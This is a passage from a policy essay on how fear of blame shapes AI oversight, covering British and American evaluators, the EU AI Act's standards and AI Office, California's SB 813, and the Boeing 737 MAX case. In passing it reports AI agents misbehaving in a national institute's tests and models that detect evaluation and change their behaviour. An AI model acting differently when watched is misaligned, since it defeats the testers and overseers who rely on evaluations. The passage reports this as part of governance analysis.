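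However, voluntary access has drawbacks. Medicines agencies receive far more data from companies than any AI evaluator does, because companies cannot sell a drug without supplying that data. An evaluator that relies on developers' goodwill has to consider whether a harsh report will lose it access to the next model. Developers may also want a say in what evaluators publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

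Reynolds's fear of losing access has some basis, since Britain depends on American models. British customers lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, but the American government caused that interruption, not a British law. The companies are also less hostile to rules than his argument implies. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories had said intervention was needed, and Anthropic said after the Fable episode that it wanted the American government to have legal power to block unsafe models. Companies may still like the idea of a law more than a particular law that delays their own product.

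The need for access is therefore a good reason not to give the institute enforcement powers, but a much weaker reason not to give them to any other body in Britain.

A wish to avoid blame could also explain why nobody has the power to stop a model. If ministers had it, the public could blame them for a release error when they failed to use it and for a delay error when they used it wrongly. Without it, they can say the decision was the company's. But this explanation fits Reynolds badly. He went on the BBC to argue against a law, which will make him easy to identify if an untested model causes a disaster. Narayan's September promise to keep every option open was much safer for a politician worried about blame. Dependence on American companies and a hope that AI will bring economic growth explain the delay at least as well.

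The founding of the institute is even weaker evidence that ministers wanted to avoid blame, because an evaluator takes so little control away from them that its expertise alone could justify creating it.

### Papers that would show the motive

Better evidence would come from officials' advice to ministers about the bill, drafts of the bill and the papers on whether to make the institute an arm's-length body. If officials warned that a power to stop models would leave ministers answerable for every release, and ministers dropped the power for that reason, that would strongly support the blame-avoidance explanation. Records of companies threatening to withhold their models would instead support Reynolds's explanation. Notes of Burnham's calls on 28 November with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would also help show which explanation is right.

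Byrne seems to have been looking for something like this when he wrote to Narayan on 16 September. Narayan replied that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation "last week", and instead enclosed a newspaper article he had written. His denial covers only one letter in one week, so it does not show what ministers had told each other at other times.

None of these papers seems to be public. The public documents, such as Narayan's statement and the prime minister's announcement, give the reasons ministers would want to give whatever their motive. British freedom of information law lets the government withhold papers about policy it is still forming. Hallett's inquiry could obtain ministers' private messages and officials' advice on COVID-19 because it had the legal power to demand them.

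## Standards committees and private verifiers in Europe and California

The European Union already has the kind of binding AI law that British ministers have put off. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. But the Act states most of these duties in general terms and leaves the details to private bodies, so responsibility for each duty is divided among several organisations.

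### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Article 9 of the Act, a company must identify what could go wrong with a high-risk system, reduce the risks and test the result. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, official online text). The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. Legislators had argued over this wording. The Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed that companies reduce risks as far as possible, while Parliament wanted a test of reasonableness.

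The Commission then asks two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. This "presumption of conformity" is valuable because a company that doesn't follow the standard has to show its own compliance.

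The European Commission requested standards in ten areas in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It defined risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. It wanted the standards to ensure that high-risk systems do not pose "unacceptable risks", but did not define that term.

The committee's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company that wants to sell the product therefore makes the value judgement that legislators left open. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the company also checks its own compliance before the sale.

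Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants overall, but 4 per cent of those over 50. One company accepts any error rate up to 5 per cent for an age group, so it sells the software. Another requires that no group's rate exceed one and a half times the overall rate, or 3 per cent here, so it withholds the same software. Both criteria are objective. The draft regulates how companies set and update their criteria, so they can't pick any number they like, but it allows differences like this.

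The committee may have had an innocent reason for not specifying acceptable levels of risk, as it seems to have followed a convention. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, contains almost the same sentence about not specifying them. A single number could hardly suit both exam software and industrial machinery. The convention works less well for AI, however. StandICT.eu, a European standards project, notes that many methods exist for setting acceptable risks to health and safety, while methods are lacking for other risks. For example, an engineer can compare a new machine's injury rate with an old one's, but there is no established figure for how many people software may unfairly turn down for a job.

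### Who answers for the standard

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the standards process was closed and dominated by large companies. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had to monitor the process and assess the finished standards. But it called standardisation a private activity and said it was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance".

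This understates the Commission's influence. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their level of detail, among other things. The Commission also ruled that an existing international standard on managing AI was unsuitable for the Act, partly because it used "risk" in a different sense. Under the Commission's checklist for the final review, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which would give the Commission grounds to object to the draft on risk. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonised standards (those written at the Commission's request to support EU law) form part of EU law, so the Commission could not plausibly disown one it had approved.

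Outsiders have more trouble finding out who wrote the text. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use what they heard in meetings. The Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, but it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominated, but the independents could include consultants with undisclosed clients, which was one of the complainant's worries.

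The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), it found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

If certified or self-checked software later did serious harm, legislators could say they had required the risk to be acceptable. The Commission could say it doesn't write standards, the committee could say it doesn't set risk levels, and the company could say it followed the standard. The effect is blame obfuscation, and the private status of CEN and CENELEC may add to it, since Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues found that the press blamed everyone less after EU governments turned to an outside body. But nobody designed this arrangement to escape blame for AI. The EU has written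 product laws this way since 1985, mainly because legislators lacked the time and expertise to specify every product.

### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly delayed. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025. On 23 June 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of 31 August, which they also missed.

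Some of the delay arises because AI is hard to standardise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points to AI's random behaviour, its dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. The committee has also added to the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and participation.

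In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if its public consultation goes well, with comments held for the next version. It calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The changes also included a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

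Only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared by late October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The draft standard on risk entered consultation in May, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's planned publication date.

Legislators had meanwhile changed the Act's timetable through a package called the digital omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the final law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

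| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to "the delayed preparation of standards" and to national governments' delays in setting up authorities and systems for checking products. These delays may have been the real reason or a technical excuse for a political decision.

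The Commission was under political pressure to delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman refused outright, but four months later the Commission proposed a postponement. It could instead have written its own "common specifications", which Article 41 of the Act allows when standards are late, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on high-risk systems, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. The duties never legally depended on the standards, which only make compliance easier to prove.

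However, the length of the postponement fits the standards' timetable quite well. If the risk standard appears in March 2027, companies will have about eight months to adopt it before December. Politicians were also open about wanting to help business. They advertised the package as simplification and used it to soften unrelated duties, such as training staff in AI, which suggests that they wanted credit for the relief. Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, presented the decision as an achievement, so she had little need for a scapegoat.

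The final dates are the best evidence that legislators accepted some responsibility. The Commission had proposed to link the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with fixed dates only as a backstop, so slow committees would have determined when the law applied. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators vote openly for another delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks this may only have postponed the problem, since Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

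Late standards were probably both a real reason for the postponement and a convenient one. They were not a sufficient reason, because the EU went ahead with enforcing its rules on general-purpose models without harmonised standards for them.

### The AI Office and its scientific panel

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. In place of standards, the Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show compliance but doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

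Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

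These powers make the office a regulator, unlike the British and American testing bodies. It still doesn't approve models before release, so in the imagined hospital attack the model would probably have reached the market in Europe as well. The difference is that members of the European Parliament could afterwards ask why the Commission hadn't used its powers during the five months the model was on sale. The office is part of the Commission, so commissioners would have trouble presenting it as an independent body that had let them down.

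A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers to investigate. If it does, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.

That discretion is useful because it makes the Commission visibly responsible for its decision. If the Commission had to act on every alert, it could attribute an unpopular withdrawal to the scientists, much as British ministers did with SAGE. After an alert, it also can't claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, just as American officials couldn't after Amazon's warning in the Fable case. But the article on alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them, and if the Commission ignored an unpublished alert, it would face little pressure until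 something went wrong.

The panel also has reasons to avoid blame, since a needless alert would do its members little harm but silence before a disaster could ruin their reputations. They may issue alerts too readily, and the Commission may learn to take them less seriously. This is an inference from how medicines agencies behave, and the system is too new to test it. In autumn 2026, some enforcement was still being planned. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on 17 September.

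### California's plan for private certifiers

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given private bodies a larger role than CEN and CENELEC have. The state's attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set safety standards and audit AI developers. Participation would have been voluntary, but developers that met such an organization's standards would have gained protection from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over improper or harmful use of their models.

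The case for this is that small private organisations may have the expertise to keep up with AI better than a government department can, and they can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the Trump White House, had proposed a similar scheme with federal licences. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion piece supporting his plan, argues that courts cannot sensibly assign liability for the misuse of such a general technology. It also notes that the private bodies could revoke a certificate at any time.

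In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that the scheme attracts developers only if they fear unpredictable lawsuits, which gives its supporters a reason to leave liability law in a bad state. A private body also has no power to stop a reckless release, and the threat of losing legal protection may not deter a developer who expects the next model to transform the world. A government that hands over the work may also lose the ability to understand it. Leicht would accept private certification only if the state also made a serious effort to build up its own expertise.

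He also compares the certifiers to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost $50 million, and two licensed certifiers offer the same legal protection. Meeting the strict certifier's standards would cost $30 million, compared with $5 million for the lenient one's. The developer would pick the lenient certifier, and the strict one would lose business. The attorney general could revoke the lenient certifier's licence, but would need enough expertise to recognise the leniency before a disaster exposed it.

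The arrangement would appeal to politicians after a failure. The attorney general would only have licensed the certifier, the certifier would only have applied its standards, and the developer would have a certificate. Victims would lose much of their ability to hold any of them accountable in court. The European presumption of conformity is narrower, because it concerns compliance with the AI Act and doesn't bar an injured person from suing. Nothing in the public arguments for SB 813 suggests that its supporters wanted to protect politicians. Their wish to limit developers' liability and get around slow government is enough to explain their support.

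The state senate's appropriations committee blocked SB 813 in 2025. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but gives them no such protection. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, has continued to promote the idea, including to the federal government.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

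Aviation has a longer record of private certification, including a disaster that investigators have examined in detail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, selected Boeing employees could do much of this work for the FAA while Boeing still paid them. An FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw these employees, who numbered about 1,500. For the 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

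The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could set it off, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds and limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

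The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, and an earlier review by the Transportation Department's inspector general established much of who knew what:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
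- In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design.
- On the day Boeing approved the stronger version, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed.
- FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version. Key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

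The FAA therefore had part of the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it. Boeing's delegated employees had more of it and worked for a company that was racing to catch up with Airbus. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had warned pilots, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

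Boeing took most of the blame. It dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and in January 2021 agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA. Prosecutors thus treated the FAA as a victim. The House committee was harsher on the agency, accusing it of "grossly insufficient oversight". Forkner was the only individual whom prosecutors put on trial. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

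Congress attracted less attention, although it had encouraged delegation. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash, the president signed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more fully. Both chambers had passed it by large majorities. Legislators then spent two years investigating how the FAA had delegated. They had probably not encouraged delegation to create a scapegoat. Manufacturers wanted faster approvals, and the FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary also judged the system sound overall.

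Applying the Boeing comparison to AI certifiers is an inference. The bodies in SB 813 would not have been the developers' employees, which would have removed some of the pressure on them, but developers would still have chosen them. Boeing's arrangement was better in one respect, because Boeing had no certificate that protected it from lawsuits. Families of the dead sued, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensation in the Ethiopian case. A certified AI developer could have used its certificate to resist similar claims.

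In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify on its behalf, though they still work for the manufacturer. The law also bars managers from interfering with these employees and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

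## What the cases share, and what they predict for AI oversight

Central banks, medicines agencies, science advisers and AI bodies differ on five points that affect who gets the blame when something goes wrong.

| Body | Who sets the acceptable risk | Power to forbid | Who controls publication | Protection of head and budget | Can success be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | The Fed chose its own inflation target | Sets interest rates itself | The Fed | Strong: removal only for cause, own income | Largely, from inflation and jobs figures |
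| Bank of England | The Treasury sets the target | Sets interest rates itself | The Bank | Strong: limited grounds for removal, own income | Largely, against the target |
| FDA | The agency, drug by drug | Yes | The agency, under the health secretary | Weak: no removal protection, and Congress votes part of the budget | Partly: harm from approvals shows, harm from delay mostly doesn't |
| SAGE | Ministers | None | The government | None of its own | Only by modelling what would have happened otherwise |
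| US AI centre | No public standard | None | The administration | None | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Undefined | None | The institute, inside a ministry | None | No |
| CEN-CENELEC committee | Left to companies | None | The private standards bodies | Private, outside ministers' control | Partly: whether standards arrive on time |
| EU AI Office | The Commission, under a general law | Yes, through the Commission | The Commission | None apart from the Commission | No |

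The older cases suggest five ways that fear of blame could distort AI oversight. Applying them to AI is inference, and some of the five have hardly any evidence from AI yet.

### Vague mandates

A vague goal lets legislators criticise a body whatever the outcome, as Congress can with the Fed. Mandates are therefore likely to be vaguest where voters want conflicting things, such as safer models and faster growth. They are likely to be clearer where experts roughly agree on a number that politicians can defend, such as 2 per cent inflation.

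American proposals fit this pattern. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced *S. 3952* in the US Senate in February 2026. According to its long title, the bill would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools, support research, and promote innovation so that companies of all sizes "can succeed and thrive". The title doesn't rank these aims, which could easily conflict if a bad test result threatened a company's launch. The existing American centre has similarly broad duties, which, according to the think tank IFP, include bringing experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the whole field and distributing the findings.

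Goals can also be vague because a government hasn't agreed on them, not because it wants to avoid blame. In Britain, Breese reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

The broadest evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). They read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills that twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, had published by 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China to focus on places that have to govern models built elsewhere. The United Kingdom is included even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, presumably because an American company owns DeepMind. The team chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and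 they warn against generalising from it.

The study found 136 provisions that call on someone to evaluate AI or check claims about it. The great majority name a kind of test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failing. Legislators can write numbers when they want to. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and South Korea uses 10²⁶ as one of three conditions for its strictest class. But these numbers determine which models the rules cover and don't limit how dangerous a model may be. If a government wrote a checkable limit on danger into law before a disaster forced it to, that would count against the prediction.

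### Responsibility without power

In Hill's experiment, even a powerless agency drew blame away from legislators. A minister who wants protection from blame is therefore likely to favor a well-known institute with few powers. It should protect the minister best where voters have heard of the institute but don't know what it can do.

Institutes without enforcement powers are common. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of their twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body, and that no safety or evaluation institute holds enforcement powers. The EU is the exception among the eleven because its equivalent body, the AI Office, is a regulator. The evaluation rules are also weak. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law on AI, apply to the company that built the model.

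The study describes the institutes as "constituted to measure and to advise" and treats any consequences for a bad result as a question of mandate. It doesn't present this arrangement as a deliberate way to escape blame, and that caution seems right. A weather service also lacks the power to close roads, but that doesn't show that ministers founded it to take the blame for car accidents.

The study also records formal powers, which may differ from influence in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study leaves out defence and national security, where some of the real power may lie, judging by the NSA's role in the United States.

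Money alone may not change the position of the American centre. A bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* doubts that even a British-sized budget would give it the authority to do its job. (CAISI was the centre's abbreviation before its latest change of name.)

A British proposal from October counts against the prediction. Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers who wanted to stay powerless and let the institute take the blame would not ask for this. The clause is hard to reconcile with the business secretary's rejection of compulsory testing a few weeks later, so it may show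 only that ministers disagree. If Parliament passed the clause and ministers used it to stop a release, the prediction would be wrong for Britain.

### Findings hidden or hedged

An evaluator, unlike a medicines agency, has no veto, so it can protect itself from blame only by choosing what to put in its reports, how firmly to word them and who gets to read them.

Suppose that after testing a model, an evaluator thinks there is a probability q that the model will help cause a serious attack. (The numbers are invented.) If it warns against the model and nothing happens, it gets 20 units of blame for scaremongering. If it reassures everyone and an attack follows, it gets 100. A hedged report, along the lines of "we cannot rule out serious misuse", brings 20 units after an attack and 5 if there is none. The expected blame is then

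- 20(1 − q) for the warning,
- 100q for the reassurance,
- 20q + 5(1 − q) for the hedge.

The hedge brings the least blame when q, the probability of disaster, is between about 0.06 and 0.43. An evaluator that minimised blame would therefore use the same words for a 10 per cent chance of disaster as for a 40 per cent chance, and a minister could not tell from the report which one it meant.

Hedging is likely to be worst where the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill, as the British institute does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that this arrangement has come under threat. Suppression is more likely to come from politicians, and we should expect it where they control publication and the finding concerns a model they could have acted against.

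The halt to the American centre's reports fits the prediction about suppression, although security explains part of it. The British evidence mostly points the other way. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute's July account of agents misbehaving in its own tests recorded nineteen incidents across ten test runs. A body preoccupied with blame would be unlikely to count its own failures so carefully.

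The institute's letter to the prime minister is a harder case. The directors' phrase "highly uncertain" could be a hedge, but they also made a definite judgement that critics could hold against them. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

Honest uncertainty should vary with the evidence and shrink as tests improve, while defensive hedging would stay much the same from one model to the next. Once an institute has published a few dozen reports, researchers could check this by comparing the confidence stated in them with what later happened. It would also count against the prediction if evaluators regularly published findings that embarrassed their own governments.

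### Too cautious or too permissive

A minister or regulator who can stop a model can distort the decision itself. The approval threshold for medicines applies here too: release the model if the probability that it is harmful is below L(delay) / (L(delay) + L(release)). Suppose the two errors do equal harm. Officials expect full blame for delay, because their country might lose a race, but only a fifth of the blame for harm from a release. The threshold rises from 0.5 to

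1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

If 100 models each had a 60 per cent chance of being harmful, and each wrong decision counted as 1 unit of harm, releasing them all would cause 60 units of harm on average, and holding them all back would cause 40. But officials would expect 12 units of blame for releasing them and 40 for holding them back, so they would release them.

After a disaster, the blame could easily reverse. If officials then expected full blame for releases and a fifth as much for delays, the threshold would fall to 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17, and they would hold back the same 100 models even if they had learned nothing new about them.

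The pressure now seems to be mostly against delay, at least in the United States. In September, the Brookings Institution published a discussion titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that checks before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Carvao quotes him in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, but also quotes a conservative campaigner who called such checks "welcome news".

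The victims of delay are also easier to notice in AI than in medicine, since Anthropic and its customers knew at once when they lost Fable 5. Harm from a release may be harder to trace. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists difficulty in identifying the cause of a harm as one of the problems with existing British protections. Officials might therefore expect full blame for a delay and much less for a harmful release, unless the harm is a single large attack.

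The Fable 5 episode looks like such a reversal. An administration that had promised light regulation cut off a model within about a day of one specific warning. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, calls this way of governing releases "opaque and ad hoc". One case can't show whether officials acted from fear of blame or sincere belief in the warning. A better test would compare how officials treated similar models before and after a widely reported attack. If they applied the same standard throughout, the prediction would be wrong.

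### Reorganisation after incidents

After a failure, politicians need to be seen to act. Within days they can rename a body, replace its head or move its work elsewhere, and each of these implies that the body was at fault. This should happen mostly to bodies that ministers created without legislation and whose heads are not protected from removal, such as the American and British institutes. Politicians take longer to do this to central banks because they have to change a statute.

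The AI evidence for this prediction is poor. Britain renamed its institute after a change of government, and the United States did the same in 2025. The latest American name came with a wider change of vocabulary. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. President Trump announced the change together with September's voluntary pact with AI companies (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), not as a punishment for the centre.

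The centre's first director of 2026 lost the job because of a past employer, before anything had gone wrong at the centre. In Britain, ministers responded to an incident at the institute by tightening its controls and giving its vice-chair another role.

But no incident so far has killed anyone or done damage on the scale of a banking crisis, so politicians have had little blame to avoid. That may soon change. The Straits Times reports that, according to the prime minister, Britain had more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that the country's cybersecurity agency has said Britain should prepare for one on critical infrastructure within two years. If ministers responded to such an attack by changing their own powers and leaving the institute alone, that would contradict the prediction.

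### Four other explanations

Some of these facts have causes unrelated to blame, such as a shortage of people who can do the work. Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI's abilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, so he knows the problem but also has a commercial interest in the field. The shortage explains small institutes and missing test standards, but not why an institute that has the staff lacks powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than private companies, yet it can't compel anyone to hand over a model. The shortage also doesn't explain withholding a report that the staff have already written.

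Industry influence explains weak powers better. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, writes that companies retain considerable power to define the risks of their systems and the terms on which others examine them. However, the twenty-jurisdiction study found institutes without enforcement powers even in countries with no national champion to protect, which suggests that lobbying by national champions is not the main cause. Foreign companies can also lobby or threaten to withhold their models, and governments may want AI for growth without being lobbied. A Canadian expert, for example, told the study's researchers that Canada was reluctant to pass a general AI law because it prioritised commercialisation.

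The two explanations also predict different responses to a disaster. If fear of blame drives policy, governments should suddenly become strict, even at a high cost to companies, whereas if companies control policy, the change should be small or short-lived.

A government with a real need for secrecy would hide details that help attackers but publish its procedures, its criteria and, where it could, a short verdict on each model. The American arrangement hides or omits more than that. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that nobody has established criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. Publishing such criteria would do little to help attackers.

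Novelty is probably the best explanation for the missing thresholds. The FDA had existed for more than half a century before Congress required its approval for new drugs, whereas the oldest AI institutes are three years old. Schwab and colleagues note that governments wrote many of the texts between 2023 and 2026, before anyone had settled what they were governing, but offer haste only as a hypothesis. If novelty is the cause, the gaps should close as measurement improves. If legislators still decline to define acceptable risk once engineers can estimate it reasonably well, blame avoidance becomes more convincing.

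Novelty is hard to separate from the difficulty of the task. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI, from those covering sentencing software to companies' voluntary commitments on their most advanced models. He judged the FDA's regime for medical devices that use AI strong on accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. But the arrangements that cover the most capable models also tend to have the weakest designs, so Rost can't tell whether the design or the technology causes the problems. He also acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

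### How AI differs from medicines and money

AI oversight differs from central banking most obviously because it has no agreed target. An important difference from medicine is the small number of companies. When Trump met industry leaders about the voluntary pact, the guests included executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. An evaluator that offends one drug company still has hundreds of others to deal with, but after offending a single AI company, it may be unable to examine a large part of the field.

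Because there are few companies, there are also few decisions to study. Carpenter and his colleagues could compare error rates at the FDA because they had data on more than 300 approved drugs. The American AI centre had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, most of them unpublished. Nobody will be able to calculate how often an AI evaluator is wrong for a long time. Until then, politicians can treat any single miss as typical or as a rare exception, depending on which suits them.

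AI also changes faster than drugs do. A trial result for a painkiller is still useful ten years later, while a test that found no problems with an AI model may mislead within months, once users have found new ways round its filters or connected it to better tools. Rost also notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A drug works the same way inside a trial as outside it. An AI evaluator may therefore be blamed for missing a danger despite having worked carefully.

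Some AI errors may also be impossible to reverse. A central bank can cut a rate that it raised too far, and a medicines agency can withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. This is a reason to delay the release of such models at a lower probability of harm. If a wrongful release would do ten times as much harm as a wrongful delay, officials should delay when the probability that release would be wrong exceeds 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09. Officials who expected to be blamed for only a fifth of the harm from a wrongful release, but for all the harm from a wrongful delay, would use a threshold of 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33.

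The distortion gets worse for the largest harms, because a minister can lose office only once, whether an attack kills a hundred people or a hundred thousand. Suppose a minister has to choose between a policy with a 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths and one with a 1 per cent chance of 100,000. The second policy has a hundred times the expected deaths (1,000 rather than 10), but if either disaster would end the minister's career, it is only a tenth as likely to do so.

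## Designs that keep responsibility visible, and their costs

Governments can arrange oversight so that voters see who made each decision. Politicians then have less to gain from a vague mandate, a hidden report or a scapegoat, though no institution can make their fear of a disaster proportional to the number of deaths. Nearly all the precedents come from outside AI, so applying them to AI is an inference.

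### A limit that legislators vote on

Legislators can remedy a vague mandate by voting on how much risk is acceptable and leaving the technical body to measure only whether a product exceeds that limit. They then share the blame if the limit proves wrong.

Under Dutch flood law, parliament sets a safety standard for each stretch of dike, and engineers check the dikes against it. Since 2017 the law has aimed to ensure that, by 2050, nobody living behind the main dikes faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. When the first round of checks found long stretches below standard, politicians could hardly accuse the engineers of asking for too much, because parliament had chosen the standards.

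Flood engineers have long records of water levels, but nobody can calculate the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. Legislators could instead limit something that testers can measure, such as how many untrained people complete a simulated attack using a model. The Tony Blair Institute argues that a law should leave thresholds and test methods to departments and expert bodies, because AI changes too fast for statutes. That seems right for test methods, but a threshold is also a judgement about how much danger the public should accept. A minister could propose a new threshold each year for parliament to approve. Developers would train their models to pass any test they knew, so testers would have to keep the details secret and change them often.

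### An override that ministers have to sign

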